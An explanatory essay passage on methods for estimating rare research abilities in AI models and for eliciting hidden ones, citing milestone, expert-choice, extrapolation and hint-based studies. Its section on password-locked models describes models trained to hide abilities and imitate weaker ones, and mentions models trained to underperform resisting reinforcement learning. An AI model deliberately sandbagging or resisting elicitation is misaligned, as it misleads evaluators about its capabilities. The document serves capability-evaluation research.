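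Suppose a project has four stages and the model completes each one 15% of the time, so it completes the whole project about once in 2,000 attempts. After her 300 failures, the evaluator has another $90,000 to spend. Another 300 attempts at the whole project would give her only a 14% chance of seeing a success. If each stage costs a quarter as much as the project, the same money would pay for 300 attempts at every stage. She should see about 45 successes at each, enough to estimate p to within roughly a factor of two.

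That calculation leaves out the work of preparing the starting points, and it assumes that every success goes through these four stages in this order. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks chosen because each step depended on the one before. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each stage 100 times. When they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, it fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated the model's success rate.

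In one of these tasks, about quantities of a refrigerant, the model gave the right final answer in 91% of runs, but the estimate based on milestones was 56%. Agents sometimes skipped a stage, guessed its result or took a route nobody had planned for. One agent used marathons per hour to solve a problem about running speeds, while the milestone was in kilometres per hour. A research project usually offers many more routes than these tasks, so milestones are likely to underestimate the success rate by even more.

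Dependence between stages can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose a model understands a problem in 10% of its attempts, and passes all four stages when it does and none when it doesn't. Its true success rate is 10%. But if the evaluator starts each stage with a fresh copy of the model, each copy has a separate 10% chance of understanding the problem, and multiplying the four pass rates gives an estimate of one in 10,000.

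A prepared starting point can also be better than anything the model would have produced. In one of the ten tasks, an agent had to modify a small program, run it, and modify it again. It succeeded in 1% of complete runs. Only seven of 100 attempts passed the first stage, and the programs from those seven were poor. Starting the second stage from those programs gave an estimated success rate of 0.1% for the whole task, while starting it from a program written by a person gave 4.3%.

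Later work suggests that such dependence is common in agents. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied 515 cases in which a model succeeded at a task in some runs and failed in others. The successful runs stayed slightly closer to the sequence of tool calls shared by successful runs of the same task. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the midpoint would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. If a run that has gone slightly wrong is less likely to recover, giving the model a fresh start at every stage will make it look better than it is.

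### Failures at every stage

Sometimes the model fails at every stage too. In one task, Phuong and colleagues asked two early Gemini models to implement a paper in four stages, and the models failed all ten attempts at each stage. The team estimated the chance of completing the whole task in one try at below 1 in 2,700.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used the same 40 failures to calculate the most attempts a model could make with its chance of completing the task still below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt here means one try at one stage. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only ten if the model keeps the stages it has already passed.

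The gap is so large because ten failures at a stage are compatible with a fairly high success rate. If all four stages have the same rate, the 40 failures are compatible with a rate as high as 8.8%. An agent that had to pass all four in a row would then succeed about once in 16,600 tries. An agent that kept its progress would finish within 100 attempts 98% of the time. Most research projects are closer to the second case, because a laboratory keeps a working experiment when the next one fails. A search with feedback also keeps its progress.

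Even the bound of ten attempts holds only if, whatever has happened earlier in the project, the prepared starting points are at least as favourable as the situations the agent would reach by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that testing the stages cannot confirm this. The assumption would fail if the outcomes of the stages shared a cause, such as whether the model has understood the problem, or if the agent learned from its failures or found a different route.

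### Expert choice

When a task had no clear stages, or the model was stuck at a stage, Phuong and colleagues had an expert guide it. At each step, the model wrote several possible continuations and the expert picked one that made progress. This help can be measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so a choice among eight takes three bits, and ten such choices take 30. If only one of the eight continuations would have worked each time, a model choosing at random would have made all ten choices correctly about once in a billion (2³⁰) attempts.

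But if four of the eight continuations would have worked at each step, the unaided chance is one in 1,024, and if all eight would have worked, the expert gave no help. The number of bits in the choice is therefore the most help the expert could have given, which is often far more than the model needed.

Phuong and colleagues' own formula has a similar flaw. They sorted the continuations from most to least probable according to the model, and the expert took the first one that seemed to make progress. Choosing the continuation in position i counted as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the first and 6.8 bits for the tenth. Even when the model's first choice is always right, the formula halves the estimated success rate at every step.

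Højmark and colleagues found that the resulting estimates had little relation to the true success rates and were too low on all ten tasks. The easiest task was to submit the number 1, then repeatedly double it and submit the result. The model succeeded 96% of the time, but the formula gave 0.4%.

The same group also tried asking the expert how many of ten continuations would make progress. That share estimates the success rate at that step, and multiplying the shares estimates the success rate for the whole task. This gave 98% for the doubling task. It was less accurate for the refrigerant task, where it gave 24% although the model passed every stage in 58% of complete runs. The method assumes that a model never recovers from a continuation the expert would reject, so the estimate is too low for models that notice their mistakes. But the expert always continues from the best option, which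 may make later steps easier than usual.

The expert also has to recognise progress. This is a reasonable requirement for a programming task, but it is much harder to meet when the step is choosing between two research directions that both look promising.

### Likelihood of a known solution

If someone has already solved the problem, the evaluator can calculate the probability that the model would write that exact solution, even if it never has. She gives the model the problem followed by the solution, reads off the probability it assigns to each word given all the words before it, and multiplies these probabilities. Phuong and colleagues used such a calculation when their other methods failed.

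Computing the probability that the model assigns to a known solution takes little compute and can measure probabilities too small to detect by sampling, but it counts only one way of writing one solution. Suppose a proof has 100 places where either of two words would do equally well, which gives about 10³⁰ versions of the same proof. A model that always wrote one of these versions, and was equally likely to write any of them, would succeed every time but assign each version a probability of about one in 10³⁰. The method also leaves out entirely different proofs. The result is therefore a lower bound on p, and it is usually too low to be useful.

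One remedy is to measure the probability of only the decisive part of a solution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability of a single key word, given the text before it, to estimate how often models would reveal dangerous information. In a research solution, the key word might be the name of the method that solves the problem. But the text before it may already contain most of the insight, so a high probability might only show that the model can finish someone else's argument.

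A study of 100 openly available models gives another reason not to rely on a single overall likelihood. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) had the models score 500 recorded attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulation, then compared these scores with how often each model succeeded at new tasks of the same kind. The average log-probability that a model gave to the recorded actions had a correlation of only 0.20 with its success rate. Predictions based on which actions a model gave high probability to in which situations had a correlation of 0.88.

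The pattern was much less informative in some other environments. The method also required the success rates of the other 99 models, because it predicts that a model will do about as well as models with similar patterns. If no model has yet succeeded at a research task, the method has nothing to base such a prediction on.

### Extrapolating from the highest success rates

An evaluator with many different prompts or problems may be able to predict rare successes from the prompts or problems on which the model comes closest to succeeding. Jones and colleagues developed this idea to predict harmful answers. A test might include 1,000 prompts while the released model receives millions, and a few of those could be far more likely to produce a harmful answer than any in the test. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test prompt was to produce the harmful answer, took the ten highest probabilities,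 and extrapolated from them to the larger number of prompts.

The method first converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. Statistical theory predicts this for the extremes of many common distributions, though not all. The method then fits a line to the ten points and extends it.

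Suppose the best of 100 prompts typically succeeds once in a million attempts, and the best of 1,000 once in 10,000. Testing ten times as many prompts reduces the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. The straight line implies that each further tenfold increase will reduce the remaining exponent by a third. The best of 10,000 prompts should then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the best of 100,000 about once in 60.

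If the best of the 1,000 prompts had instead succeeded once in 100,000 attempts, the same calculation would give a success rate of about one in 3,000 for the best of 100,000 prompts. A tenfold change in one measurement therefore changes the forecast about fiftyfold. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecast steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on which prompts are in the test.

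They tested their forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the rest must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which matters in safety testing because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

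Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. A smaller test instead measured how often sampled answers contained a key word. Its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but the probabilities were also much larger to begin with. This test needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. At $300 per attempt, the same test on research projects would cost at least $300 million.

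Extrapolation also needs some measured success rates above zero. If all 300 attempts failed, there is no line to fit. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a small number of samples to predict pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for large k. It assumes that the success rates of different problems follow a flexible curve called a beta distribution, fits that curve to the observed successes, and spends more samples on the hardest problems. This method predicted pass@k better than earlier ones, but it has the same problem when no attempt succeeds on any problem, because the best fit is then a success rate of zero everywhere.

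If the language model solves some problems and not others, the method gives a forecast for the rest, but the forecast depends on the assumed curve. Kazdan and colleagues assume that every problem has a success rate above zero, so their method predicts that the language model will solve all of them given enough attempts. An evaluator therefore can't use it to show that a problem is beyond the language model.

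Other researchers look for rare events by approaching them in small steps. Multilevel splitting resembles an evolutionary search, but it also estimates the probability of the rare event. It uses levels on a continuous score instead of hand-picked milestones, and multiplies the shares of candidates that pass each level to get that probability.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used splitting to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular word, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some earlier methods often gave an estimate of zero in this range because they never found an input that produced the word. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting was more accurate than the best earlier method on two of the three models. When underestimates counted much more heavily,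 an older method that tended to guess too high could do better. An evaluator testing for dangerous abilities might reasonably prefer overestimates.

In these experiments, the computer could calculate exactly how close each candidate was to producing the word. Nobody has a comparable score for how close a research proposal is to being excellent.

### Choosing a method for research

Partial credit is usually the best place to start, because it needs neither fixed stages nor a single correct solution. The requirements should describe what any good solution must achieve, such as ruling out the obvious alternative explanation, rather than name the technique the original researchers used. Recently finished, unpublished projects also work well, because the researchers know which mistakes were tempting. These researchers should write the requirements before they see any of the model's attempts.

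Milestones suit the parts of a project that come after the plan is settled, such as getting the code to run or reproducing a baseline result. In a study like that of Kirgis and colleagues, starting some agents from the original researchers' plan and others from the agents' own plans would help show how much of the trouble came from planning and how much from carrying out the plans.

Expert choice is the most useful method for testing judgement, provided that the experts count how many of the options were good. Suppose a project involves five decisions, and on average three in ten of the model's suggestions are worth following. A model choosing at random among its own suggestions would get all five decisions right about once in 400 attempts. With an expert choosing, it might finish the project, which would show that the model can come up with every necessary idea but can't reliably tell which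 ones are good. This method would be expensive, since an expert has to read 50 suggestions for each project, and the experts' choices could be wrong.

The probability that a model assigns to a known solution is much less useful. If the solution is public, a high probability may reflect memory. If it is unpublished, a low probability may only mean that the model would have solved the problem differently. Calculating the probability takes little compute, however, so it can still be used to compare two versions of a model, for example to see whether training has made a particular unpublished idea less likely. Extrapolation is practical only for research tasks where each attempt takes little compute and at least a few attempts succeed, such as short proofs or small optimization problems.

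None of these methods can establish that the ability is absent, because a model with a low estimate might still succeed by a route nobody measured. They are better at showing whether more attempts at the whole task are worth running. If the model passes each of four stages 15% of the time, a few thousand attempts have a good chance of producing a success. If it has failed 300 times at one stage, from several different starting points, the researcher would do better to find out what the model is missing there.

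## Helping the model: demonstrations, hints and fine-tuning

One way to find out what a model is missing is to help it and see how much its work improves. An expert might show it two good research plans or tell it which assumption to question. If this small amount of help makes the model much better, even on problems unlike those in the plans, the model probably had the ability already. If it improves only in proportion to the information the expert supplies, and only on the topics that information covers, the expert has taught it something new.

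### Why a little help can be enough

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses information theory to explain the difference between bringing out an ability a model already has and teaching it a new one. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example with a number as its answer shows the model which kind of reply to give, whereas learning arithmetic from scratch would take far more examples.

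They measure in bits how much a model takes in from its training examples. The surprise of a correct answer is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it, so an answer with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. The excess description length is the sum, over all training examples, of

(surprise just before training on the example) − (average surprise on new examples after training).

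Suppose the surprise starts at 10 bits and ends at 2 for two models. If the first model's surprise drops to 2 after one example, its sum is 8 bits. If the second model's surprise falls steadily over 1,000 examples, its sum is about 4,000 bits. Both models end up equally good, but the second needed 500 times as much information.

Skills with many separate parts tend to be slow to teach. If a task requires 50 facts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to cover them all. But a quick improvement at the start can mean that the model has only learned the format of the answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

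*Bits That Count* tested these ideas on tasks including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Models that already had the relevant knowledge needed orders of magnitude less information to reach a given performance, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights, and this closed up to half the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 weights can store about as much as 200 characters of plain text, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

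### Separating the two explanations

An evaluator can vary the number of demonstrations and test the model both on the kind of problem they show and on a kind they don't. The success rates below are invented to show the two patterns:

| Demonstrations | Ability already there, same kind | Ability already there, new kind | Ability taught, same kind | Ability taught, new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
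| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 8 | 24% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 32 | 25% | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| 128 | 25% | 21% | 22% | 3% |

An evaluator who tried only 128 demonstrations and tested only on the same kind of problem would see 25% or 22% and could not tell the two cases apart.

She should also give the same demonstrations to a weaker model. If it improves as much as the stronger one, the demonstrations probably contain most of what the task requires. If it doesn't, the stronger model contributed something, though that could be faster learning. Testing on the new kind of problem helps rule this out, because two demonstrations from number theory can hardly have taught a model to design a biology experiment, however fast it learns. The weaker model should at least be able to follow the instructions and carry out the individual steps, or its failure will be weak evidence of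 how much the demonstrations contain.

Another comparison uses demonstrations with the right form but the wrong content, such as plans that have the same headings and confident tone as good plans but make poor decisions. Any improvement from these demonstrations comes from format or style.

### Models with an ability hidden on purpose

To test whether methods like these work, researchers need a model with a hidden ability they already know about. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) created such models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, by training each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The researchers then tried to restore the good answers without the password. The models are small by current standards, but the researchers knew how well each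 one could answer, which they would not know when testing natural abilities.

For programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, fine-tuning on four demonstrations worked nearly as well as on 512, and one was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. That makes sense because a choice among four options provides at most two bits of information, while a worked solution shows much more about how the model should behave.

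Demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in other subjects too, even when the researchers had used a different password for each subject. Demonstrations from a subject in which the model had never performed below its ability did not help much. Putting examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, did not help at all.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model ended up better than the weaker model but often far below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations there were. An evaluator whose experts are worse at a task than the model could therefore badly underestimate the model. For explaining errors in code, even good demonstrations did not bring the model to its hidden level, probably because it could not imitate them well. Demonstrations in the style the model used when given the password always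 brought it very close to that level.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning using only scores. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems per round, the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 of the best answers, and they repeated this for 50 rounds. This restored most of the programming ability and most of the ability to explain errors, if the model's initial visible behaviour was good enough. It worked less well for mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, because the model rarely produced good solutions. A few demonstrations restored almost all of that mathematical ability. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing when the visible behaviour was random text.

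This is direct evidence for the first premise of the argument about hidden research ability. The weights certainly contained the skill, but reinforcement learning did not bring it out because the model did not use it in its attempts.

An artificially hidden ability probably differs from one that nobody has brought out before. A locked model may contain a simple switch that a few examples can flip, and the researchers had trained it to perform well once the switch was flipped. A natural research ability may be spread across many skills that the model has never used together. The locked models also visibly imitated good answers, though poorly, which gave reinforcement learning something to start from. These differences all suggest that a natural ability would be harder to bring out. In a test with tiny models on an artificial task, models locked throughout training needed two to four times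 as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards, which supports this, though the difference isn't large.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) later developed another way to train password-locked models and compared more methods of revealing what they can do. Fine-tuning again worked best. Examples in the prompt helped this time, as did writing the start of the model's answer, but directly altering the model's internal activity was not effective. Deliberate withholding is a separate problem. In *Exploration Hacking*, models trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning, but current models show little tendency to do this unprompted.

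### Reinforcement learning from one problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on a single problem. The model's score on a set of 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Training on one geometry problem also improved algebra and number theory. As with wide gains from a few demonstrations, this implies that the model already had much of the ability.

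The experiment also shows how easily an evaluator could misread such a gain. One of the training problems asks for the wind speed that would put a given pressure on a sail. Wang and colleagues compared training on this problem with several kinds of help that contain less mathematics:

| Help given to the model | Score on the 500 problems |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| The sail problem and a solution in the prompt | 59.0% |
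| 20 training steps that only encourage more random word choices | 63.4% |
| Reward for any answer in the required format, right or wrong | 65.4% |
| Reward for the right answer | 72.8% |

Rewarding the format alone produced about 80% of the gain. The untrained model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and only 60% of its responses contained an answer in the required format. After 60 steps of training on the sail problem, 97% of responses did, and the score had risen to 69.8%. The remaining 7 points, which are the difference between the last two rows, are better evidence that the training also improved the model's mathematics.

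A version of the same model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%. So training on the single problem mostly raised the first model to the level that ordinary training would have reached. The first model already had the latent ability, and its developers already knew how to bring it out.

The result also provides little evidence about very rare successes. The untrained model could nearly always do the key steps of the sail problem and had trouble only with the final cube root. Training on a problem that it almost never solved raised the score by just 9 points, less than rewarding the format did. Although the model trained on only one problem, it attempted that problem 1,024 times per step, or about 61,000 times in the first 60 steps. At $300 per attempt, that many attempts at a research project would cost about $18 million.

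### Hints on problems that the model never solves

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, an evaluator can add a hint that lets some attempts succeed, then train the model on those successes. The important question is whether the model still does better without the hint.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) collected mathematics problems that a model with 4 billion parameters almost never solved, even with up to 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually produced successes on only about 6% of them. Rewarding the model for more random word choices did not help. Mixing in easier problems did not help either, because the model mostly got better at the easy ones. This result differs from that of the earlier experiment with star-shaped networks, where the easier problems were smaller versions of the hard ones.

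Qu and colleagues then showed the model the opening of a human solution and told it to continue. They trained it on each problem both with and without the opening. The model had to find the rest of the solution itself, and training reinforced only what it wrote, whereas distillation would have trained it to reproduce the human solution. It solved about 10% more of the hard problems within 16 attempts. On recent competition problems, without hints, it scored up to 58% with one attempt and 83% with 16, up from 48% and 77% before training.

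They suggest that the gain carries over because the model often goes back and reconsiders earlier steps, so while working from the human opening it also practises the kind of reasoning it would need at the start of the problem. If this is right, hints should work less well for a model that never revisits the steps it is given.

Other experiments also found gains that survived without the hint, though most were small:

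- *QuestA* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same problems with and without partial solutions. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 60.4% without hints and to 63.3% with them.
- Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, gave three models a hint whenever every attempt in a group failed. Average scores were 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Hints also raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, which GRPO alone left unchanged.
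- *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gave hints only for the steps where a model got stuck and gradually withdrew them. The trained model stayed ahead of both the base model and ordinary reinforcement learning at every number of attempts tested, but its lead shrank as the number grew.

Developers use the method on larger models too. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving the model part of the reasoning on hard problems and showing less of it as the model improves.

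These results do not settle whether the hints brought out an ability or taught one. Chen and colleagues come closest to settling it, because their models wrote their own hints. A model saw the correct answer, explained why it was right, and reduced the explanation to a general hint about the knowledge required. Such a hint can contain only what the model already knew and what it learned from the answer. Hints from a stronger model produced larger gains, up to 3.4 points, but may have taught the model something new. Abstract hints worked best. Revealing the answer made the results worse, perhaps because a model can justify an answer it already knows without learning to find it.

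*Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) shows why success with a hint is, by itself, weak evidence that a model already has an ability. On about 8,000 problems, a model failed all four attempts at 26% of them without help, and it did steadily better as the hints approached a complete solution. Almost any model would improve this way, because the last hint contains the answer. Training with partial solutions raised the average score on a set of benchmarks only from 79.4 to 80.1.

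*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much a success depended on its hint by comparing how likely the model is to write the successful attempt with and without the hint. If the two probabilities are close, the success depended little on the hint, and the paper proves that such successes transfer better to the problem without the hint.

The same probabilities can be used to estimate p, the success rate without help:

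p = (success rate with the hint) × (average of probability without the hint / probability with it).

If half of the hinted attempts succeed and the ratio averages 1 in 1,000 over those successes, then p is 1 in 2,000, and the evaluator has found this without making thousands of attempts. This method, called importance sampling, covers every solution that the hint leads to, whereas the likelihood of a known solution covers only that one. But a few attempts usually dominate the average, so a small sample tends to give too low an estimate. An attempt that mentions the hint will also have a probability close to zero without it.

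### Helping a model do research

Helping the model would make a rare research ability much easier to study. If two demonstrations raised the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, an evaluator would have a 96% chance of seeing a success in 30 attempts. At $300 each, those attempts would cost $9,000. The precision of the grader from the earlier example would also rise from 1.8% to 67%, unless the demonstrations made the failures more convincing.

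Good demonstrations are hard to find. Qu and colleagues say that the long, explicit reasoning used to train language models is prohibitively expensive to get from human experts, even for mathematics. Research papers are plentiful, but they leave out most of the decisions that an evaluator wants to demonstrate, because they present the direction that worked and seldom mention the ones the researchers considered and dropped. A model fine-tuned on papers could learn to write like a good researcher while still choosing research directions poorly. No published study seems to have tested this with expert research demonstrations, but the quick gains from format in the sail experiment make it a serious concern.

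Better demonstrations would come from the notes from unpublished projects. For each decision, the researchers would record what they knew at the time, which options they considered, what they chose and why. The evaluator would then create a second set with the same layout and tone but worse choices. If both sets improve the model's proposals equally, the model has learned their style.

Even a small version of this experiment needs 120 proposals, 30 each from the unaided model, the model with good demonstrations, the model with the style-only set, and a weaker model with good demonstrations. An expert reading one proposal each weekday afternoon would need 24 weeks to get through them, and testing in a second field would take more time.

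A quicker test would be to have the model choose between pairs of research directions. The evaluator could fine-tune it on decisions from one field and test it on pairs from another, with both options rewritten in the same style. On 100 pairs, a rise from 50% to 65% correct would be just enough to distinguish from chance. Each answer is a single word, so she could also calculate how many bits the model took in. This would test only whether the model can recognise a good direction, so she would still need some full proposals to see whether it can think of one.

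A hint about which of its ideas a model should pursue supplies the judgement that the evaluator wants to test, as expert choice does. A suggestion to look for another explanation of the main result gives away much less. The evaluator could give increasingly detailed hints and record the least detailed one that leads to a success. She could then try the same hint on a project where it is equally appropriate but the solution is different.

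If the model has already produced a few excellent proposals, those may be the best demonstrations, because the model has shown it can write them and the locked models responded best to examples close to their own way of writing. An evaluator who found 27 good proposals while testing her grader could fine-tune a copy of the model on half of them and check whether good proposals become more common in fields the training set did not cover.

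If demonstrations, hints and fine-tuning all fail, the researcher needs to check whether they could have brought out a hidden ability. She can take a model that already does some research task well, such as finding the flaw in an experiment, train a copy of it to hide that ability, and give the copy the same amount of help. If the help restores the copy's ability but doesn't improve how the model under test chooses research directions, that model probably lacks a readily available ability to choose them. If the help fails on the copy too, the test could not have found a hidden ability even if one existed.
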